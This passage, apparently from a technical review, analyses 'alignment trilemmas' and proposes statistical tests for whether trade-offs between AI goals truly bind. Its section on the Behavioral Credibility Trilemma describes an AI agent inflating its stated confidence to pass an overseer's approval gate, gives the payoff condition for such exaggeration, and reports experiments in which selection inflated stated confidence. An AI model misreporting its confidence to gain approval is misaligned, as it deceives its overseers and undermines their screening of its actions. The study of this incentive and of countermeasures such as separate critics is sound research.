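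Even taken at face value, the formula doesn't make the goals infeasible. With $d=50$, a population of a million, $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.001$ and $\kappa=1$, it gives a minimum of about $10^{16}$ operations. This is the bottom of the range that Sahoo and colleagues quote, $10^{16}$ to $10^{51}$, and a hundred-millionth of the $10^{24}$ operations of pretraining at which Zhang and colleagues compared benchmark scores. The formula passes $10^{24}$ only at about 77 dimensions, so whether it constrains anyone depends on $d$, which nobody has measured. The population size is also in the denominator, so the minimum number of operations falls as the population grows, which is the opposite of what the argument requires.

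For current systems, Sahoo and colleagues give $\varepsilon$ as more than 0.3 to 0.5 across cultures and $\delta$ as about 0.1 to 0.2, but they describe no experiment that produced these values and say they have not validated where current models fall. They also write that current systems have a lot of room to improve before reaching theoretical limits. If so, the trilemma does not constrain those systems and can't explain their present failures, although the paper describes them as "computational necessities".

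Their call for researchers to map the trade-offs empirically is more useful than the bound. They also suggest restricting the problem, for example to about 30 core values or 100 realistic attack scenarios. Either restriction could remove the exponential scaling, which is another reason to doubt that the bound constrains ordinary development.

### Helpfulness, calibration and autonomy

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves a more precise threshold claim. In its model, an AI agent chooses an action and reports how confident it is that the action will succeed. An overseer approves the action with a probability that depends on the report. Helpfulness means choosing the action with the highest reward on every task, calibration means reporting the true probability of success, and full autonomy means the overseer approves every action.

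The main assumption is that on a share $\mu$ of tasks, the best action's probability of success is below the approval threshold, the reported probability at which the chance of approval reaches one half. The theorem follows almost immediately, because on these tasks a helpful agent chooses the best action, a calibrated agent reports a probability below the threshold, and the overseer then approves less than half the time. Autonomy is therefore at most $1-\mu/2$, or $1-\mu$ if the overseer always rejects reports below the threshold.

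In a constructed example, the overseer requires 90% confidence, and on 5% of tasks the best action succeeds only 70% of the time. Those tasks also have a safer action, but it earns 0.3 less reward. The agent can fully achieve any two of the three goals by giving up part of the third.

| Goal given up | What the agent does on the 5% of tasks | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Reports 70% and accepts rejection | 5% of actions rejected |
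| Calibration | Reports 90% | 0.002 in squared error |
| Helpfulness | Takes the safer action | 0.015 in reward |

The losses are in different units, but all are proportional to $\mu$, so the theorem's practical importance depends on the size of $\mu$. As evidence, Lovén and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that language models were substantially uncertain on 15% to 40% of benchmark tasks. If the best action fell below the threshold on all those tasks, an overseer who always rejects low reports would approve between 60% and 85% of actions. But uncertainty on a task doesn't necessarily mean that the best action falls below a particular threshold, and models from 2022 are a poor guide to current ones. The share also depends on how hard the tasks are and where the overseer sets the threshold. It is almost certainly above zero, which is enough for the theorem to hold, but a developer would have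 to measure it to learn whether the trade-off matters.

The theorem also requires unusually strict calibration, in which each report equals the true probability of success for that task. Under the usual definition, actions reported at 92% only need to succeed 92% of the time on average. If the agent's best actions succeed 92% of the time overall, it can report 92% on every task, clear the 90% threshold and achieve all three goals. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that identical reports would be useless to an overseer who wants to screen individual actions, which is a good reason for the strict definition. The agent would still get a perfect score on standard calibration tests.

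Their analysis of incentives is more informative than the impossibility itself. Suppose the agent's payoff is

$$-w_C(r-p)^2+w_A R\,q(r),$$

where $p$ is the true probability of success, $r$ is the report, $q(r)$ is the probability of approval and $R$ is the reward for an approved action. The weights $w_C$ and $w_A$ set the importance of calibration and autonomy. With a sharp threshold at $r_0$, exaggerating pays whenever $w_AR>w_C(r_0-p)^2$. For a threshold of 0.9 and a true probability of 0.7, it pays if $w_AR$ is more than 4% of $w_C$.

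An overseer can allow for this by raising the approval threshold. If $w_AR/w_C=0.04$, the agent will exaggerate by at most 20 percentage points to gain approval, so an overseer who wants to approve actions with at least a 70% chance of success can set the threshold at 90%. The agent will then inflate its reports for actions between 70% and 90%, which pass, and report honestly on actions below 70%, which fail. Every approval decision is correct despite the inflated reports, so the impossibility does not make this overseer's screening less accurate. This solution requires the same reward to be at stake on every task. It also fails if $w_AR/w_C$ exceeds $(1-0.7)^2=0.09$, because the agent would then report 100% for some actions that the overseer wants to reject.

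Lovén and colleagues propose two responses to the trilemma. One is to bind the agent to honest reports and hand the blocked tasks to a competent person or system. The other is to have a separate critic, with no stake in autonomy, report the confidence. Both keep helpfulness and calibration but give up autonomy on the blocked tasks. Losing that autonomy is often no sacrifice, since an overseer who sets up an approval gate presumably wants it to block something.

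Lovén and colleagues also ran an experiment with 540 configurations of best-of-N and repeated it on two more families of open-weight models. All five of their hypotheses held, with standardized effects from 1.10 to 5.35, though they note that the method behind the largest figures exaggerates them. The experiment selects responses using the same kind of payoff as the theory, which combines calibration with a reward for passing the gate. The results are good evidence that selection under this payoff inflates stated confidence in real model outputs, but they do not show that developers train deployed systems on such a payoff. Lovén and colleagues say that standard RLHF and DPO have no term that rewards calibration, so they attribute overconfidence in those systems to a flawed proxy, not to the trilemma.

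### A trilemma as shared vocabulary

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) use the term for a different purpose in *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety. Their "Alignment Trilemma" is part of a framework for describing how scores diverge from the qualities they are meant to measure. They intend the framework to clarify hypotheses and terminology, not to establish what causes the failures. Evaluators can use such a trilemma as a reminder to check several goals, even if nobody has proved that the goals conflict.

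Ulurmak and Kurban's review also points to a practical obstacle to testing the other claims on released models. They found no single safety protocol that covers several dimensions and that developers apply consistently across leading models. Developers differ in the attacks they consider, the number of attempts they allow and the judges they use. Two models' safety scores may therefore differ because of the tests, and a trade-off plotted from those scores could be an artifact.

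## Testing whether a trilemma binds

A single success refutes a threshold claim, but supporting such a claim is much harder because the claim covers systems that nobody has built. Testing a slope claim requires an estimate of the frontier's slope, and testing a cost claim requires measurements at several problem sizes.

### Refuting and supporting a threshold claim

Suppose the claim is that no system can score 0.8 on three pass–fail tests at once. A system that passes 84% of 500 prompts on each test has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the lower 95% confidence limit is 81% and the claim fails. With 100 prompts per test, the limit would be 78%, which is too low to refute the claim. Researchers do not need to correct for running three tests, because if one true score is below 0.8, the chance that its limit wrongly exceeds 0.8 is at most 5%, whatever happens on the other two. But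 if they picked the system as the best of many, they should score it again on fresh prompts.

To support the claim, a researcher can take the runs that meet the first two thresholds and put an upper confidence limit on the third score. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the highest and second-highest third scores among those runs, and let $L$ be the highest that such runs could ever reach. If the share of runs within a small distance $e$ of $L$ is proportional to $e^k$, then in large samples $\big((L-g_1)/(L-g_2)\big)^k$ is uniform between 0 and 1. With 95% confidence, therefore,

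$$L\;\le\;g_1+\frac{c}{1-c}\,(g_1-g_2),\qquad c=0.95^{1/k}.$$

If runs are spread evenly up to the limit $L$, $k=1$ and the multiplier is 19. Top scores of 0.40 and 0.39 give an upper limit of 0.59, which supports the claim that 0.8 is unattainable. But if KL divergence and all three scores vary from run to run, and the frontier slopes in every direction, only runs close to the best point in all four respects come near $L$. Then $k=4$, the multiplier is about 77, and the same two scores give an upper limit of 1.17, which is above the top of the scale. The formula also assumes exact measurements.

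### Four systems and three goals

The systems in this constructed example share a base policy and a KL budget. Each is scored on the three goals of Gaikwad's earlier trilemma: strong optimization, fidelity to human values, and generalization to new prompts.

| System | Optimization | Fidelity | Generalization | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Q | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
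| S | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| T | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Mixture of P, Q and S | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

The trilemma does not bind for T, even though every other system beats it on two goals and loses to it on the third. A developer could answer each prompt with P, Q or S, chosen at random with probabilities 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40. That mixture stays within the KL budget and scores 0.7 on every goal, 0.1 higher than T. If every score has an independent standard error of 0.02, the gain on each goal has a standard error of 0.023, so noise is unlikely to explain it.

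Data envelopment analysis (DEA) allows such mixtures and gives T a score of 0.6/0.7, or 0.86. The free disposal hull (FDH) compares T only with single systems, none of which is at least as good on all three goals, so T's FDH score is 1. A developer who must deploy one network therefore doesn't know whether T can improve. A new run scoring 0.65 on each goal would show that it can.

The target of 0.8 on every goal has a total of 2.4 and lies outside both estimates. Mixtures that score at least 0.8 on the first two goals reach at most 0.5 on generalization. One new run could make the target achievable, even if that run missed a threshold itself. For example, a system with scores of 0.78, 0.82 and 0.90 misses the optimization threshold, but using it for five sixths of prompts and P for the rest would give 0.80, 0.82 and 0.82.

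### When mixing is legitimate

The DEA result for T depends on the scores being averages over responses. Many measures of robustness are not.

Sahoo and colleagues, for example, measure robustness as a pass rate over perturbations. Suppose a policy needs an average value of at least 0.5 to pass, and there are two equally common kinds of perturbation. One policy has a value of 0.6 under the first kind and 0 under the second, and another has the reverse. Each passes half the time, but an even mixture of the two has a value of 0.3 under both kinds and never passes. If the higher value were 1 instead of 0.6, the mixture would have a value of 0.5 under both kinds and always pass. Mixing can therefore lower or raise this measure, and the only way to find out which is to test the mixture directly.

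Guarantees about every response are even more fragile. If one policy never reveals dangerous instructions and another always does, an attacker who gets ten tries against an even mixture of the two will succeed at least once with a probability of 99.9%. However, one worst-case measure does allow mixing. If the attacker must choose an attack before the random draw, and robustness means the average value under the worst attack, the mixture is at least as robust as the weighted average of its components' robustness.

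For measures that don't average, FDH is the safer method. A developer can also evaluate the mixture as a separate system and add the result to the data.

### Dual prices and slope claims

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value whose unknowns can be read as prices. When all systems have the same budget, the dual of T's DEA program is

$$\min_{p\ge0}\;\max_i\;p\cdot y_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad p\cdot y_T=1,$$

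where $y_i$ lists the three scores of system $i$ and $p$ lists the prices of the three goals. The program looks for the prices most favourable to T. It fixes T's value at 1 and makes the most valuable system worth as little as possible. Here the best prices are equal, at 1/1.8 each, and P, Q and S are all worth 2.1/1.8, or 1.17. T's DEA score is the reciprocal, 0.86.

The ratio of two prices is the rate at which the goals trade off on the estimated frontier. Between P, Q and S, raising fidelity by 0.1 lowers the other two scores by a total of 0.1. If a goal's price were zero, giving up some of it would not improve the others. A slope claim implies that all three prices are positive everywhere on the true frontier.

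Positive trade-off rates on an estimated frontier are only weak evidence that the trilemma binds. Suppose a developer could reach 0.9 on all three goals at once. If P, Q and S were the only runs so far, the estimated rates would be the same, because each system happens to be poor at something. The rates can also be ambiguous at a corner. Starting from P, the estimate implies that gaining generalization requires giving up some fidelity or optimization, but giving up even more generalization gains nothing.

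A more direct test is to start from the best available system and train new ones with extra weight on one goal, while requiring no loss on the others. If well-tuned attempts keep failing at many points along the frontier, the slope claim becomes more credible, but one clear success shows that the starting system was not on the frontier.

A scaling experiment could test the claim by Sahoo and colleagues that the required computation doubles with each added dimension of context. A researcher could vary the number of yes-or-no context features and measure the computation needed to reach fixed error levels. Doubling implies a 32-fold rise from 5 features to 10 and again from 10 to 15. If computation grew as the cube of the number of features, it would rise 8-fold and then 3.4-fold. Slow growth would refute the claim for the preferences tested, though not for the worst case. Sahoo and colleagues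 also say that robustness collapses when about 5% of annotations are corrupted, which a researcher could check by deliberately corrupting labels.

### Why a missing success is weak evidence

If 100 independent training runs all miss a target, the true success rate for such runs could still be as high as 3%. That figure applies only to runs like those sampled. A new algorithm could do much better, and many existing systems were never trained for all three goals.

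Estimating the whole frontier is harder with three outputs than with one. According to Simar and Wilson, with one input and three outputs the error shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ for FDH and $n^{-2/5}$ for DEA. Halving the error takes about 16 times as many runs with FDH and 5.7 times as many with DEA. They also describe an effective sample size, which is the number of observations that would give an error of the same order in a correctly specified parametric model. For 100 runs, the effective sample size is about 10 with FDH and 40 with DEA.

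Ulurmak and Kurban compare ten models on capability, behavioral safety and governance, and call the results descriptive. They are right to be cautious, because ten models give an effective sample size of about 3 with FDH and 6 with DEA.

When outputs are highly correlated, Simar and Wilson suggest combining them to reduce the number of dimensions. That is a poor solution here because combining two goals removes the trade-off between them from the analysis. They also warn that failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't make it true, since there may be too little data to detect a modest violation. The fact that nobody has beaten this system therefore doesn't prove that nobody can.

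The absence of a system that achieves all three goals is stronger evidence that a trilemma binds if people have searched hard for one. The same issue arises in discrimination law, where an employer may lose a case if a less discriminatory way of selecting people exists. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) cites an argument that the firm, not the person suing it, should have to search reasonably for alternatives. A developer who blames a trilemma for a system's weakness is in a similar position, and usually has far better means to search than outsiders do.

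### Two tests that are too easy to pass

Economists have a trilemma of their own. A country supposedly can't combine an independent monetary policy, a stable exchange rate and free movement of capital. Aizenman, Chinn and Ito (2008), in *Assessing the Emerging Global Financial Architecture*, scored countries from 0 to 1 on each goal in each year and fitted

$$1=a\,M+b\,E+c\,F+\text{error},$$

where $M$, $E$ and $F$ are the three scores and the coefficients differ between groups of countries. If the goals trade off linearly, some weighted sum of the scores should be constant. The adjusted $R^2$ was above 94%, which they took as confirmation. They called the trilemma binding when the average prediction was close to 1. By this standard it has bound industrialized countries since the early 1990s, but developing countries have fallen below 1 since 2000.

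Much of that fit is built into the method. The left-hand side never varies, so $R^2$ has to measure variation from zero instead of from the mean. Three unrelated scores, each with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, would give

$$R^2=\frac{3\mu^2}{s^2+3\mu^2}.$$

With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, this is 0.95, even though there is no trade-off. Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would give 0.90. The average prediction is no better as a test, because in this kind of regression it always equals the unadjusted $R^2$ over the full sample, so it can't exceed 1 and will be close to 1 whenever the scores vary little relative to their means.

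The regression has an $R^2$ of 0.996 when applied to P, Q, S and T, even though T can improve by 0.1 on every goal. Its prediction of 0.89 for T is a hint that T is unlike the others, but a reader could easily ignore it because the overall fit is high.

Aizenman and colleagues anticipated an objection to using a constant as the dependent variable, so they also regressed monetary independence on the other two scores and obtained similar graphs. The slopes from that regression are more informative than the original $R^2$, because they would be near zero if the goals were unrelated and negative if there were a trade-off. For language models, though, differences in resources could hide the negative slopes.

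Ito and Kawai (2012) rebuilt the three indexes and found that they add up to two, as they should if countries can fully achieve two goals out of three. This is a stricter test because the weights are fixed in advance. But a real trilemma would fail this test if many countries were inefficient, because their scores would add up to less than two.

Biologists look for trade-offs in the shape of trait data, an idea Shoval, Sheftel and colleagues proposed in *Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space* (2012). Suppose an animal's performance at a task declines with the distance between its traits and those of an ideal specialist in that task. With two tasks, any animal off the line between the two specialists is worse at both tasks than an animal at the nearest point on the line, because that point is closer to both specialists. Natural selection should therefore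 leave animals near the line. With three tasks, they should fill a triangle with a specialist at each corner.

The axes here are traits, such as relative tooth sizes, not task scores. The equivalent plot for language models would show features such as response length and refusal rate.

The standard test of whether a triangle is real compares the data with shuffled versions in which the traits are independent. *Pareto optimality, economy–effectiveness trade-offs and ion channel degeneracy* explains that this can produce false positives because related species inherit correlated traits from common ancestors, so their data can look more structured than shuffled data even without a trade-off. After an early critic raised such concerns, Ramote, Dekel and colleagues (2013), in *Response to comment on 'Evolutionary trade-offs, Pareto optimality'*, ran new tests designed to avoid counting related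 observations as independent and reported that their predictions still held. A later algorithm also allows for shared ancestry.

Language models have the same problem in an extreme form. Suppose a researcher plots 300 models fine-tuned from three base models, and each family forms a tight cluster. The three clusters will nearly always form a triangle, because any three points that aren't in a line do. Shuffling the features would break up the triangle, so the test would give a highly significant result even though the data contain only three independent families.

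Even a genuine triangle would not prove that its members are on a frontier. *ParTIpy*, a recent software package for this analysis, is based on the assumption that evolution has pushed organisms towards the frontier, and uses the triangle to infer their tasks. For trained models, that assumption still needs to be tested.

### A ceiling from outside

Runs can show only that a target is possible, so showing that one is impossible requires an outer bound. For average scores, a bound on weighted totals is enough. For nonnegative weights $w$, let $h(w)$ be the highest weighted total that any policy within the budget can reach. A target is out of reach if its weighted total exceeds $h(w)$ for at least one choice of weights.

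Gaikwad's theorem about conflicting objectives gives such a bound. Its stronger form limits the total to $3-2\alpha m$, where $\alpha$ is the share of cases in conflict and $m$ is the smallest margin. The earlier values of 0.05 and 0.3 give a ceiling of 2.97. The target of 2.4 is below this ceiling but above the 2.1 that the runs reach, so it may or may not be achievable. If measurements gave $\alpha=0.5$ and $m=0.7$, the ceiling would be 2.3 and the target would be impossible.

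A KL budget sets another ceiling. If the three scores are average rewards on the same prompts, their mean is also an average reward, so the square-root ceiling from the theory of tilted policies applies to it. Suppose that on every prompt the base policy's three rewards are jointly normal, each with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If they are uncorrelated, their mean has a standard deviation of 0.115, and raising all three averages to 0.8 takes at least 6 nats of KL divergence. The minimum is 15 nats if each pair has a correlation of −0.3, and 3.75 nats if each pair has a correlation of +0.3.

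Researchers could estimate those correlations from base-policy samples before training. They would still need an assumption about the upper tails, because reweighting samples underestimates the frontier on average, so the estimate alone can't serve as an upper bound.

The closest existing test comes from research on algorithmic fairness. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, consider algorithms that make a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. One algorithm is better than another if it raises neither of two groups' error rates, doesn't widen the gap between those rates, and reduces at least one of these three quantities. If a lender's current algorithm has error rates of 20% and 30% for the two groups, one with rates of 18% and 25% would be better.

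In a graph of the two error rates, the pairs that would improve on the lender's algorithm form one convex region and the achievable pairs form another. The algorithm is on the frontier exactly when a straight line can separate the two regions. Liu and Molinari find the edge of the achievable region in a given direction by weighting the two groups' errors and choosing, for each kind of person, the decision with the lower expected weighted error. Data on people's characteristics and outcomes are enough to estimate those expectations, so the estimated edge applies to every algorithm that uses those characteristics, including ones that nobody has trained. DEA can't provide such an estimate because it uses only the systems in the sample.

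The null hypothesis is that the algorithm is on the frontier, and rejecting it means a less discriminatory alternative exists. The test statistic is $\sqrt n$ times the square of the distance by which the regions fail to separate, where $n$ is the number of people in the data. For an algorithm on the frontier, sampling error in the distance is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the statistic shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. This makes its critical value hard to set, and the unsquared distance would be easier to use.

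Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend the approach to three dimensions by letting accuracy and fairness have different measures. They also handle missing outcomes, such as whether rejected loan applicants would have repaid. For one pair of measures, if the data show that an algorithm is not on the frontier, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. A developer whose safety tests cover only some prompts could apply the same standard, accepting a change only if it would be an improvement under every plausible result on the untested prompts.

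For language models, the policy tilted by the weighted reward corresponds to the best decision for each person. Researchers could therefore use one set of scored base-policy samples to estimate $h(w)$ for many weightings, then test whether a trained system lies on the resulting boundary. The margin of error would have to allow for the estimate's downward bias.

### A decision rule fixed in advance

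A developer who doesn't state a rule beforehand can call almost any disappointing result a trade-off. The rule should specify the system, the KL budget, the measures, the thresholds, the size of the search and whether mixtures count. It should also set the smallest gain that matters, here 0.05, and the largest loss that can be ignored, here 0.01.

| Verdict | For a particular system | For a threshold claim |
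|---|---|---|
| Slack | On fresh prompts, an alternative within the budget gains at least 0.05 on a goal named in advance and loses at most 0.01 on each of the others, with 95% confidence | One system's lower confidence limits clear all three thresholds, which refutes the claim |
| Binding | A ceiling rules out every such alternative, with 95% confidence | A ceiling is below the target's weighted total, with 95% confidence, which supports the claim |
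| Undecided | Neither | Neither |

By this rule, T has slack if mixtures count and the 0.1 gain holds on fresh prompts. If only single networks count, T is undecided.

Whether the trilemma binds for P is also undecided, even if a proved ceiling of 2.3 on the total makes the target of 0.8 on every goal impossible. P's total is 2.1, so the ceiling leaves room for a gain of up to 0.2 with no losses. An alternative that met the rule's standard for slack would raise the total by at least 0.03, so only a ceiling below 2.13 would establish that the trilemma binds.

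The rule should also state how far its assumptions can fail before the verdict changes, as Acerenza and Rosas ask of stochastic frontier models. Gaikwad's bound excludes the target when $2\alpha m$ is more than 0.6. With estimates of $\alpha=0.5$ and $m=0.7$, the target is still excluded if the true margin is above 0.6 and $\alpha$ is as estimated, or if the true share of conflicting cases is above 0.43 and $m$ is as estimated. If the confidence interval for either quantity extends below its cutoff, the threshold claim is undecided.
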